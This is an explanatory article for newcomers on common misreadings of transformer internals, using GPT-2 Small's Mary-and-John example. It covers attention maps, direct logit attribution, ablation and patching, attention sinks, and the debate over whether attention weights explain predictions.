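# Common misreadings when newcomers interpret transformer internals

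## What does a newcomer see on first looking inside a transformer?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and almost every large language model in use today is one. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a chatbot writes its answers by repeating that step. Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in the computation, but the numbers have no labels. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from these numbers what procedure the network carries out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

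Newcomers usually start with ready-made tools that turn a transformer's internal numbers into pictures, scores or lists of example texts. Each tool measures something specific, and newcomers misread the result when they treat it as the answer to a larger question. For example, they may take a picture of where one component draws information from as an explanation of why the model answered as it did. To see the difference, they need to know the parts of a transformer.

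GPT-2 Small is the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 124 million parameters (learned numbers), which is tiny by present standards, but later models keep its general design. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it usually continues with "Mary", as an English speaker would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how it does this, and the sentence has been a standard test case ever since.

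### One sentence, from input to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Spaces and capitals matter, so "Mary" with a space before it is a different entry from "Mary" without one. The Mary-and-John sentence has fourteen tokens, one for each of its thirteen words and one for the comma.

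A lookup table gives each token a vector, which in GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers, and a second table gives a vector for the token's position. The sum of the two is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. The sentence has fourteen of these streams, and the model predicts the next word from the one at the final "to". Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another only through it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding the negative.

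GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each made of an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of network). Each attention layer has twelve attention heads that work in parallel, so the model has 144 heads. Only these heads move information between positions, and in this kind of model they can move it only from earlier positions to later ones.

A head determines which positions to read from and what to copy from them. To select the positions, it computes a query vector at its own position and a key vector at every position up to and including its own. The better a key matches the query, the higher the score for that position. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. To determine what to copy, the head computes a value vector at each position, adds these vectors up in proportion to the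 weights, and writes the result, after one more linear map, into the residual stream at its own position. The two steps use separate learned parameters, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the choice of positions can be studied apart from the content that the head takes from them.

Newcomers easily forget that attention heads connect positions, not words. At the start of the model, the residual stream at the second "John" holds little except that token and its place in the sentence. A few layers later, it may also hold the fact that the name has occurred before. Nanda notes in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that a head may move a fact about a token, such as that it ends the sentence's subject, without moving the token's identity. So a head that gives a large weight to "John" may not be copying the name.

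The MLP layer works on each position separately. In GPT-2 Small, it consists of 3,072 neurons. Each neuron compares the residual stream with a learned pattern of 768 numbers and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds another learned vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the input weights as pattern detectors and the output vectors as what the detectors contribute when they fire.

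Before each layer reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. GPT-2's version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each one. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction. The division makes it hard to work out how much each component contributed, because the divisor depends on what all the components have written to the stream. Researchers commonly record the divisor from an actual run and treat it as a constant.

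A final normalisation and a linear map called the unembedding turn the stream at "to" into about 50,000 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A logit is a possible next token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the normalisation's divisor is held fixed, the step from stream to logits is linear. The stream is the sum of the two starting vectors, 144 head outputs, twelve MLP outputs and some constant terms, so each logit is the sum of one contribution from each.

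### The preference for Mary over John

The usual measure of success on this sentence is the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by a total that is the same for every token. In a comparison of two tokens the total cancels:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [ P(Mary) / P(John) ]

A logit difference of zero means the model gives the two names equal probability. Nanda recommends this measure because it isolates the choice between the two names. Many parts of the model help predict that a name should come next, but they raise both logits about equally, so their effect cancels in the subtraction.

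Across 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1 in favour of the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. But its average probability was 49%, so about half of the probability went to other continuations.

The choice of score can change the result considerably. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, gave the same model 300 such prompts and required the first word it produced to be exactly the right name. It passed 79.7% of the time. Most of the failures came from the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" instead of a drink or a book. The model failed on 42 of those, compared with 19 of the other 255. This result is compatible with the 99.3% because the logit difference compares only the two names, while the exact-answer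 score counts any word other than "Mary" as a failure, including "the" as well as "John".

### Four ready-made views

For this sentence, GPT-2 Small produces 144 attention patterns, one per head, each with 105 weights. Each weight is the share of attention that the head at one position gives to a position it can read from. An attention map shows one of these patterns as a grid or as lines between words, and people commonly infer from it which words the model relied on. The maps can look persuasive. Wang and colleagues found three heads in the later layers that give the right name an average weight of 0.59 at the final "to", so a map of one of these heads tends to show a heavy line from "to" back to "Mary".

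Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits the logits into pieces and measures how much one component's output, read straight through the final layer, raises or lowers a chosen logit or logit difference. People commonly infer that this score is the component's importance to the prediction. The method is appealing because a single run of the model yields a ranked list of every head and MLP layer, each with a positive or negative score.

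People studying a neuron usually start with a list of its max-activating examples. To make the list, a researcher runs the model over a large collection of text and keeps the passages on which the neuron has its highest values. The list shows only the top of the neuron's range on that collection, but readers commonly infer that the neuron represents whatever the passages have in common. Nanda considers a clear pattern in such a list to be weak evidence.

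The last view is more a habit than a tool. A beginner writes a few hundred prompts from a template and finds that some internal value correlates with something the model does. The beginner has measured only a correlation across those prompts, but infers that the value is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour, on these prompts and on others.

In a recent example, Moghadasi and Ghaderi used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the model's internal space that is taken to stand for a property of the input. Of the 24,576 features in their dictionary, the one that best separated failures from successes had the automatic label "cryptographic keys" and was on average about 56 times as strong on the failures.

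### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several kinds of input with no evident connection. Nanda gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of dice and also for pictures of poets. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which sets neurons apart from arbitrary directions in the same space and gives newcomers some reason to hope that each neuron stands for one thing. Nanda judges that idea mostly right for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and at best slightly right for transformers.

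One explanation is that the model has too few dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but the vocabulary alone has about 50,000 entries, and the model must also keep track of grammar, topic and much else. It can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition, but overlapping features interfere with one another when they occur together.

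Sharing a direction causes few problems when features are rare. Suppose two features share a direction, one as positive values and the other as negative, and each occurs independently on 1% of inputs. The arrangement then works on about 2% of inputs and fails on the 0.01% where both occur. The same reasoning applies to the neurons of an MLP layer if the model has more than 3,072 properties worth computing there. Much of the detailed evidence comes from toy models, and Nanda calls it extremely unclear whether the neat geometry found in them also appears in real models.

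Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Even when there are no more features than neurons, the features may not line up with individual neurons, so that each feature spreads over several neurons and each neuron takes part in several features.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

Saying that a component "matters" to the answer is ambiguous, because it can affect the output in two ways. For example, an attention head can affect the logit difference between Mary and John directly, because the residual stream carries the head's output to the final layer. It can also affect the difference indirectly, because later heads and MLP layers take the head's output as part of their input, so their own outputs change with it.

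The direct effect is the change in the output when one alters the head and holds the middle box at its original values. The indirect effect is the change when one leaves the head alone and gives the middle box the values it would have taken if the head had changed. The total effect is the change when one alters the head and lets everything after it respond. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) sets out these definitions for language models. They come from the general theory of causation, where *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) explains them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's direct effect is its effect with each patient's aspirin held at the untreated level. Its indirect effect is the effect the extra aspirin would have without the drug.

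Direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing for this patient without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, yet the treated patient recovers. Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, so there is no reason to expect their direct and indirect effects to add up to the total.

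These quantities are hard to measure in medicine because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. But one can run a network on the same sentence repeatedly and set any internal value by hand. McGrath and colleagues also note that, because of the network's layout, only a component at the final token position can directly affect the prediction made there. Whatever a head writes at the second "John" can therefore affect the prediction only if a later head moves it to the final token, "to".

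### Ablation and patching

In ablation, researchers replace a component's output and measure what changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but the component may rarely or never output zero in normal use. If a number in the output always lies between 100 and 102, later layers may rely on it as a near-constant, and setting it to zero can break the model on every task, whatever the number's role in the task being studied. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average output or its output on a different input.

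Replacing an activation with its average removes only the information that varies across the texts used to compute that average. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead used averages from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This kept the information that a name belongs in that place but removed the information about which name it should be.

The effect measured depends on where the head's output is replaced. To measure the direct effect, *Successor Heads* (2023) subtracts the head's output from the residual stream at the very end of the model and adds the substitute there, too late for any other component to respond. Replacing the output at the point where the head writes it gives the total effect. DLA approximates only the direct effect, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that measuring indirect effects requires an intervention.

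Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. For example, the original sentence can be paired with a twin that differs in one word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should end in "John". The experimenter runs the model on both sentences, then reruns the twin with one value replaced by the corresponding value from the original, and checks whether the logit difference moves towards "Mary". Replacing the starting vector at the changed name, just before "gave", must switch the answer completely, since it amounts to changing the word back. Replacing the stream at "to" after the last layer must do so too. Patches between these two extremes are the informative ones, because they show at which layers and positions the difference between the sentences affects the answer.

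### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be convincing without being right about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Its example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and supplies reasons for another model's decisions. The reasons may read very well, and nothing in the set-up ties them to how the decision came about. (Researchers who study circuits, the sets of components said to carry out a behaviour, also use "faithful" in a narrower sense. Wang and colleagues apply it to a circuit that does the task about as well as the whole model.)

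The failures on "the keys" show how easily a feature can correlate with an error without causing it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first wrote down a natural explanation, that the model has an internal direction for cryptographic keys, which the household word activates by mistake, and that this disturbs the choice of name. Both the feature's label and the statistics fitted this explanation. Then they removed the feature from the residual stream on all 45 prompts. If it had been causing the failures, the number of correct answers should have risen, but it fell from three to two. That does not show what does cause the failures, but it leaves little support for the original explanation. When they generated new sets of prompts from five random seeds, the model failed on between 75.0% and 93.3% of the "keys" prompts in each set, but the cryptographic feature was the strongest correlate in only one of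 the five.

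## Does a large attention weight mean that much information was taken from a token?

An attention map shows only the weights. How much a head takes from a token also depends on the vector that the weight multiplies, which can be close to zero. Reading a large weight as a large transfer of information from a word therefore assumes that this vector is not close to zero and that the token's position still represents the word shown there. Both assumptions often fail in trained models.

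### The two factors in a head's output

A head's last step is a linear map, so applying it to each value vector before the weighted addition gives the same result as applying it to the total. Let α_ij be the weight that a head at position i gives to position j, x_j the vector that it reads there, and f(x_j) the value vector computed from x_j after this last map. The head's output is then

output_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

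*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) writes the formula this way to show what an attention map leaves out. Position j adds the product α_ij f(x_j) to the output, but the map shows only α_ij. The paper proposes measuring the norm (length) of the whole product, which it calls norm-based analysis.

In the three-token text "Mary thanked John", an attention head at "John" can attend to all three tokens. The numbers below are invented, and the vectors have two entries instead of GPT-2 Small's 768.

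| Token | Weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Weight × f(x) | Length of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.90 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| thanked | 0.06 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.18, 0.24) | 0.30 |
| John | 0.04 | (8, 6) | 10 | (0.32, 0.24) | 0.40 |

The output is the sum of the three products, (0.59, 0.48). The attention map would show a heavy line from "John" to "Mary" and almost nothing else, yet "Mary" contributes least.

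*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (Bricken and Pehlevan, 2021) found many tokens in GPT-2 that received very little attention weight but had value vectors long enough to dominate the weighted sum. Bricken and Pehlevan also trained a GPT-2 model whose value vectors all had the same length. It performed just as well, and its attention weights would be easier to interpret, but ordinary GPT-2 does not have this constraint.

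### BERT and its separator tokens

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that fills in missing words and, unlike GPT-2, reads text in both directions. Its inputs include special tokens that are not part of the text, such as a separator after each passage. In 2019 Clark and colleagues reported that these separators, along with commas and full stops, receive very large attention weights even though they have almost no content. They also found that changing the weights on the separators did not affect BERT's predictions, which suggests that BERT takes little information from them despite the large weights.

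Kobayashi and colleagues reused the same data, 992 sequences of two consecutive Wikipedia paragraphs each. The attention weights they measured agreed with the earlier report. But when they measured the products, the contributions of the special tokens and punctuation were generally small, which reversed the earlier conclusion.

For the separator, the attention weight and the length of f(x) tend to cancel each other, because the vector is usually short where the weight is large. The rank correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the special token that opens each input, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

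For ordinary words, the error from ignoring length is usually smaller. In an average head, the length of f(x) typically varies by about 22% above or below its mean, although in the most variable head the longest vector was about thirteen times as long as the shortest. Common words tend to have short vectors. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore discounts common words almost entirely through vector length, which the attention map omits.

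Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a German-to-English translation model, using links between source and target words that people consider correct as the reference. In the best layer, links taken from the weights had an error rate of 29.8%, and links taken from the norms had an error rate of 25.0%. This is some support for the norms, but it shows only that they agree better with the reference links, which the model might not rely on when it translates.

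### Direction as a third factor

The length of the product can also mislead, because vectors can cancel. Suppose that in the example above f(x) for "thanked" were (−3, −4). Its length would still be 5 and the length of its product still 0.30, but the head's output would shrink to (0.23, 0) because the product for "thanked" would partly cancel the one for "John".

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this with a signed share. They project each product onto the direction of the output and divide by the output's length, so that the shares add up to 1:

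share_ij = α_ij × (length of f(x_j) / length of output_i) × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between f(x_j) and the output. In the altered example, the shares are 39% for "Mary", −78% for "thanked" and 139% for "John". A norm-based analysis would give the same three lengths as before, so it would not show the change.

They compared the measures on four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. For each measure they ranked the tokens, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention weights were the poorest guide to which tokens mattered. Norms did better, and the signed shares did best, with direction bringing the largest single improvement. (The comparison left out attention sinks, to which the next part turns.)

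In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the weight alone accounted for 45% of the variance in a token's share of the attention layer's combined output, for tokens after the first. That is low, given that the weight is by definition a factor in the share. Weight and direction together accounted for 83%. For the first token, the weight alone accounted for 8%.

All these measures describe what attention writes into the residual stream. Whether the prediction depends on it is a separate and long-disputed matter.

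### Heads that do nothing by default

The first token is usually an attention sink, a token that receives much attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that in widely used language models the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads. In many models, this token is a special start-of-text marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to that marker.

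GPT-2 Small also has attention sinks. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports results from 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. A newcomer who opens the 144 attention patterns for the Mary-and-John sentence should therefore expect many of them to put a large weight on the first word, "When", which has little to do with who received the drink.

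A head can put a large weight on a token and take little information from it, largely because softmax weights always add up to 1, so the head can't give every token zero. Suppose a head responds to one kind of token, and the text contains none. If the head spreads its weight evenly, it writes an average of all the earlier tokens into the residual stream, which is noise to the later layers. If it puts nearly all of its weight on a token whose transformed vector f(x) is close to zero, it leaves the stream nearly unchanged.

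*One Token Is Enough* (2026) derives a limit on the length of a head's output. A sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the output is at most as long as the weighted sum of the lengths of the vectors the head reads. If a head puts a weight of 0.95 on a sink token whose vector has length 0.1, and spreads the remaining 0.05 over vectors of length 5, its output cannot be longer than 0.095 + 0.25 = 0.345. Without the sink, it could be as long as 5.

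The sink can also be described as a volume control for the head. If the sink's value vector is zero and its weight is s, the head's output is what it would have been without the sink, multiplied by 1 − s. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this form. In that case, a weight of 0.95 on the first token means that the head's output is scaled down to 5%, even though the attention map seems to show the head taking most of its information from that token.

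In real models, the sink's value vector is short but not zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that its median length was 0.05 to 0.30 times the typical length in the same head in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply, and otherwise it attends to the start marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the marker's the shortest. A large weight on the marker therefore means only that the previous token was not an apostrophe.

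### Why the first token takes this role

The first token is always available, since every later position can read it. The model can also tell it apart from the others, because in a model that reads only backwards, the first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is never a blend. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama models, the MLP layers in the first two blocks detect this unmixed signal and amplify it into a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction whatever the text. Heads throughout the rest of the model can then locate the first token reliably.

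The first position can receive large attention weights even without a special start marker. Peng and colleagues removed the marker from the input to Llama-3.1-8B, which left an ordinary word in first position. From the third layer onwards, about 95% of heads still gave that position a weight above 0.3, the same as before. In Mistral 7B, the same change reduced the share of heads across the whole model from 87% to 2%. They attribute the difference to Mistral's training, in which each token could attend to only a limited stretch of preceding text, so later tokens could not attend to the first one.

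GPT-2 Small relies on position as well. When Ran-Milo and colleagues set the first token's own vector to zero, leaving only its position vector, the average weight on that token barely changed, from 0.563 to 0.561. When they replaced the first position's vector with the second's, the weight fell to 0.017. Their explanation of the sink in GPT-2 involves learned biases and position vectors that many other models with sinks lack, so different models must produce sinks in different ways.

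These results show how the sink arises but not what purpose it serves. Barbero and colleagues argue that it limits mixing. Every attention layer blends information across positions, and after many layers the positions could become hard to tell apart. Heads that write almost nothing slow this down. In one test, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and the change spread much further through the model when they removed the start marker.

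That test doesn't isolate the sink's effect, because removing the marker can disturb other things too. In small models trained with a fixed marker, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56, a severe breakdown. The training experiments are better evidence. Models of about 120 million parameters developed essentially no sinks when trained on 128-token stretches and much stronger ones when trained on longer stretches, where there is more to mix. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink rises from 46% in the 8B model to 78% in the 405B model. This also fits the argument, although those models differ in more than one respect.

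### What a sink can carry

A sink can still affect the model's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B the sink's vector points slightly against those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' vectors have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. As they shrank the sink's vector towards zero, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They suggest that the sink cancels the small contributions that build up when a head gives slight weight to many tokens. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), which studies models that also handle other media, similarly treats the sink's vector as a shared bias added to the output at every position.

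A vector can affect the output without carrying information about the text. If every prompt begins with the same marker, and the marker can attend only to itself, its residual stream is identical for every prompt. A head that attends to the marker adds the same vector each time, and only the attention weight that scales it varies.

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first position read the whole prompt at one layer. The position then carried content from the prompt and attracted less attention. Qwen3-VL-8B's average accuracy on four benchmarks of questions about images rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. The gain is small, but it suggests that later tokens can use content at that position when there is some.

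Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two kinds of sink in DINOv2, a vision transformer in which every position can read every other. Some, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and wrote nearly the same update to every position. Setting the short vectors to zero made little difference to the model's final representations, but removing the contribution of the ordinary-length ones did change them. Both kinds appear as the same vertical stripe on an attention map, so you have to look at the value vectors to tell them apart.

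### Whether a position still stands for its word

Even when a head takes a long vector from the position labelled "John", the vector may not be about John. Each attention layer adds information from other positions to the residual stream at that position, and the next layer's value vectors are computed from the result. Attention maps still label the position "John" at every layer, even though its contents have changed.

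Suppose that in one layer a head at the second "John" gives "Mary" a weight of 0.5, and in the next layer a head at "to" gives the second "John" 0.8 and "Mary" 0.05. The route from "Mary" to "to" through "John" has a combined weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, eight times the direct weight, but the second map shows only the direct weight for "Mary". Barbero and colleagues use such products in a theorem that limits how strongly one token can influence the final stream at another position. The limit adds up the products along every path through the layers, and no single map shows those paths. Like the maps, the products leave out the value vectors, so they indicate how much information could have travelled along a path, not how much did.

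Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *LLMs Explain't* while studying abstraction. They hoped to find heads that link a word such as "Labradoodle" to its category, "dog", and followed the usual procedure of extracting the attention maps from all layers and heads and tracing the largest weights. They then tested the assumption that each position still represents its original word. By the middle layers, a token's residual stream had become much less similar to its starting vector. They also shuffled the tokens' vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically structured.

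The paper, published in January 2026, describes these results only in words, without similarity values or a measure of how structured the altered maps were, and it does not name the model used in the tests. The drop in similarity shows that a middle-layer position holds more than its word, but not that the word is gone. Anything the layers add to a stream can turn it away from its starting direction, and a later head may still be able to read the original word from it.

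Part of any attention pattern depends on position rather than on words, as the GPT-2 sink does, and that part can survive a shuffle of the words. If an altered map still looks linguistic after the shuffle, that appearance is poor evidence that the original map reflected a relation between words. Reading a weight as a link between two words is safest in the first layer, where the apostrophe head sits and the streams have not yet mixed. In later layers, this reading needs separate evidence of what the position contains.

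## Does the attention pattern explain the prediction?

Even if a head at "to" gives "Mary" a large weight, and the vector it takes from that position is long and still carries the name, the prediction may not depend on what the head wrote. Later layers might not use it, or the model might compute the same answer without it. Anyone who presents an attention map as the reason for an answer assumes that neither is happening, and researchers have debated since 2019 whether that assumption is safe.

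### Two heatmaps for one prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the assumption mainly on BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks and an older design than the transformer. A BiLSTM reads a text one word at a time, once forwards and once backwards, and carries a running state, so the vector it produces for each word can depend on the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a last step turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of weights, which people commonly displayed as a heatmap over the words.

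If the heatmap shows which words were responsible for the prediction, its ranking of the words should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared it with two others, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted.

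On IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means that the two measures agree about 68% of the time on which of two randomly chosen words matters more, compared with 50% for guessing. On posts about hockey and baseball, attention's τ with the gradients was only about 0.1. The gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, so noise in those two measures is unlikely to fully explain their weak agreement with attention.

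The result depended heavily on the encoder, the part of the network that produces the word vectors. With a simple averaging encoder, which processes each word separately, τ between the attention weights and the gradients on IMDB rose to 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM caused the lower correlation, because every word may influence each vector it produces, while the heatmap assigns each attention weight to a single word.

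Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights directly. In one negative review, the heatmap highlights "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The network scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They found other attention weights that highlight "was" and give the same score. When they shuffled the original weights at random, the score typically moved by 0.006.

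The arithmetic of the last step shows how this can happen. Let α_t be the weight on word t, and let s_t be the score that the last step would assign to that word's vector alone. For a two-class task the prediction is

σ(Σ_t α_t s_t)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the encoder has spread the negative verdict over the whole review, so that s_t is about −4.6 at every word, the weighted average is −4.6 for any weights at all, and the prediction is always 0.01.

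Jain and Wallace systematically searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the model's output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights that differed almost as much as possible. The main exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes. A few words mark the patients who have it, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

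### Erasing the most attended item

Changing all the attention weights at once doesn't show whether the inputs with the highest weights matter most to the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set single weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their main networks attended to sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Zeroing the highest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Zeroing a random sentence's weight usually changed it even less often, so the weights did carry some information about which sentences mattered.

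They then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. Ranking by gradient usually changed the decision with fewer removals than ranking by attention weight. But in networks with no encoder, where each vector still stood for its own word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace found the same dependence on the encoder.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, suggested a reason why attention can be an unreliable guide to a prediction. Training a network to classify texts doesn't require the vector at each word's position to preserve that word's identity. They added training terms that encourage this, such as a penalty on the distance between a word's starting vector and its encoded one, and concluded that attention can then be a credible guide even in a recurrent network.

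### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but criticized the experiments that used substitute weights. A trained network computes its attention weights using parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and chose new weights separately for each text. They did not show that any network would produce those weights, so the alternative heatmap is not a rival explanation of how a network works.

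Wiegreffe and Pinter also denied that an explanation has to be the only one. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the network reduces 179 weighted vectors to a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result. The network computed one of those sets, and the existence of others does not make that one false or meaningless.

Some of the tasks were also poor tests of attention. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the network to weight every word equally, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts. If a network does just as well with equal weights, being able to change its weights freely is weak evidence about attention on tasks that need it. On the Diabetes task, the same change lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

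To test the critics' claim fairly, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial networks to match the original model's predictions while attending as differently from it as possible. They then tested whether the adversarial attention weights picked out useful words. They fixed the attention weights for each text in a simple model that processes each word in isolation, and trained the rest of the model. The table gives this model's F1 scores.

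| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST (film sentences) | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. On three of the four tasks, it performed much worse with the adversarial weights than with the original ones. The gap on Diabetes (0.503 against 0.753) may partly reflect that the adversarial network at that setting was a weaker classifier than the original (0.690 against 0.775). IMDB gives clearer evidence because the two networks classified equally well there, and the simple model still did far worse with the adversarial weights.

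This is good evidence that trained attention finds words that are informative about the task, but weaker evidence about faithfulness, since a word can be informative even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded this, and the two papers disagree much less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial networks attended quite differently with little loss of accuracy, although the differences were less extreme than those in Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter also warned against treating attention as the one true account of how inputs lead to outputs.

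### From recurrent networks to transformers

Neither Jain and Wallace nor Serrano and Smith tested a transformer, and people who quote the titles of their papers often leave this out. For example, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) summarises both papers' experiments without mentioning that the main networks were recurrent. Jain and Wallace stated this limit themselves, and Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head self-attention might behave differently.

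There are good reasons to expect transformers to differ from BiLSTMs. A BiLSTM has already moved information between words before its attention layer runs, which is why shuffling the attention weights can be harmless. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. If every head at every position of the Mary-and-John sentence attended only to its own position, GPT-2 Small would have no information at "to" about which names came earlier. Attention as a whole must therefore matter to the answer. But the pattern of one head among 144 describes a far smaller part of the computation than a BiLSTM's single heatmap does. We can't tell from the 2019 results whether such a pattern explains a prediction, so researchers have had to test transformers separately.

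### More attention without better predictions

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, started from the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation relay context across a sentence. If they do, and if the relaying depends on how much attention these tokens receive, then more attention to them should help. Dangal and Shakya added a constant to the attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers, just before the softmax.

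At the strongest setting, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% in Meta's OPT-1.3B and by 24% in Llama 3.2 1B. GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant benefit. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

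The tokens themselves do matter, at least in OPT-1.3B. At 16 of the 21 distances tested, replacing the prepositions before a target word lowered that word's probability more than replacing the same number of ordinary content words did. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through what the model has computed at their positions, and that average attention describes the processing but does not control it.

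The experiment does not rule out that the model relies on the weights. Training may already have set them close to their best values, in which case increasing them further should not help. The increase was also small in absolute terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

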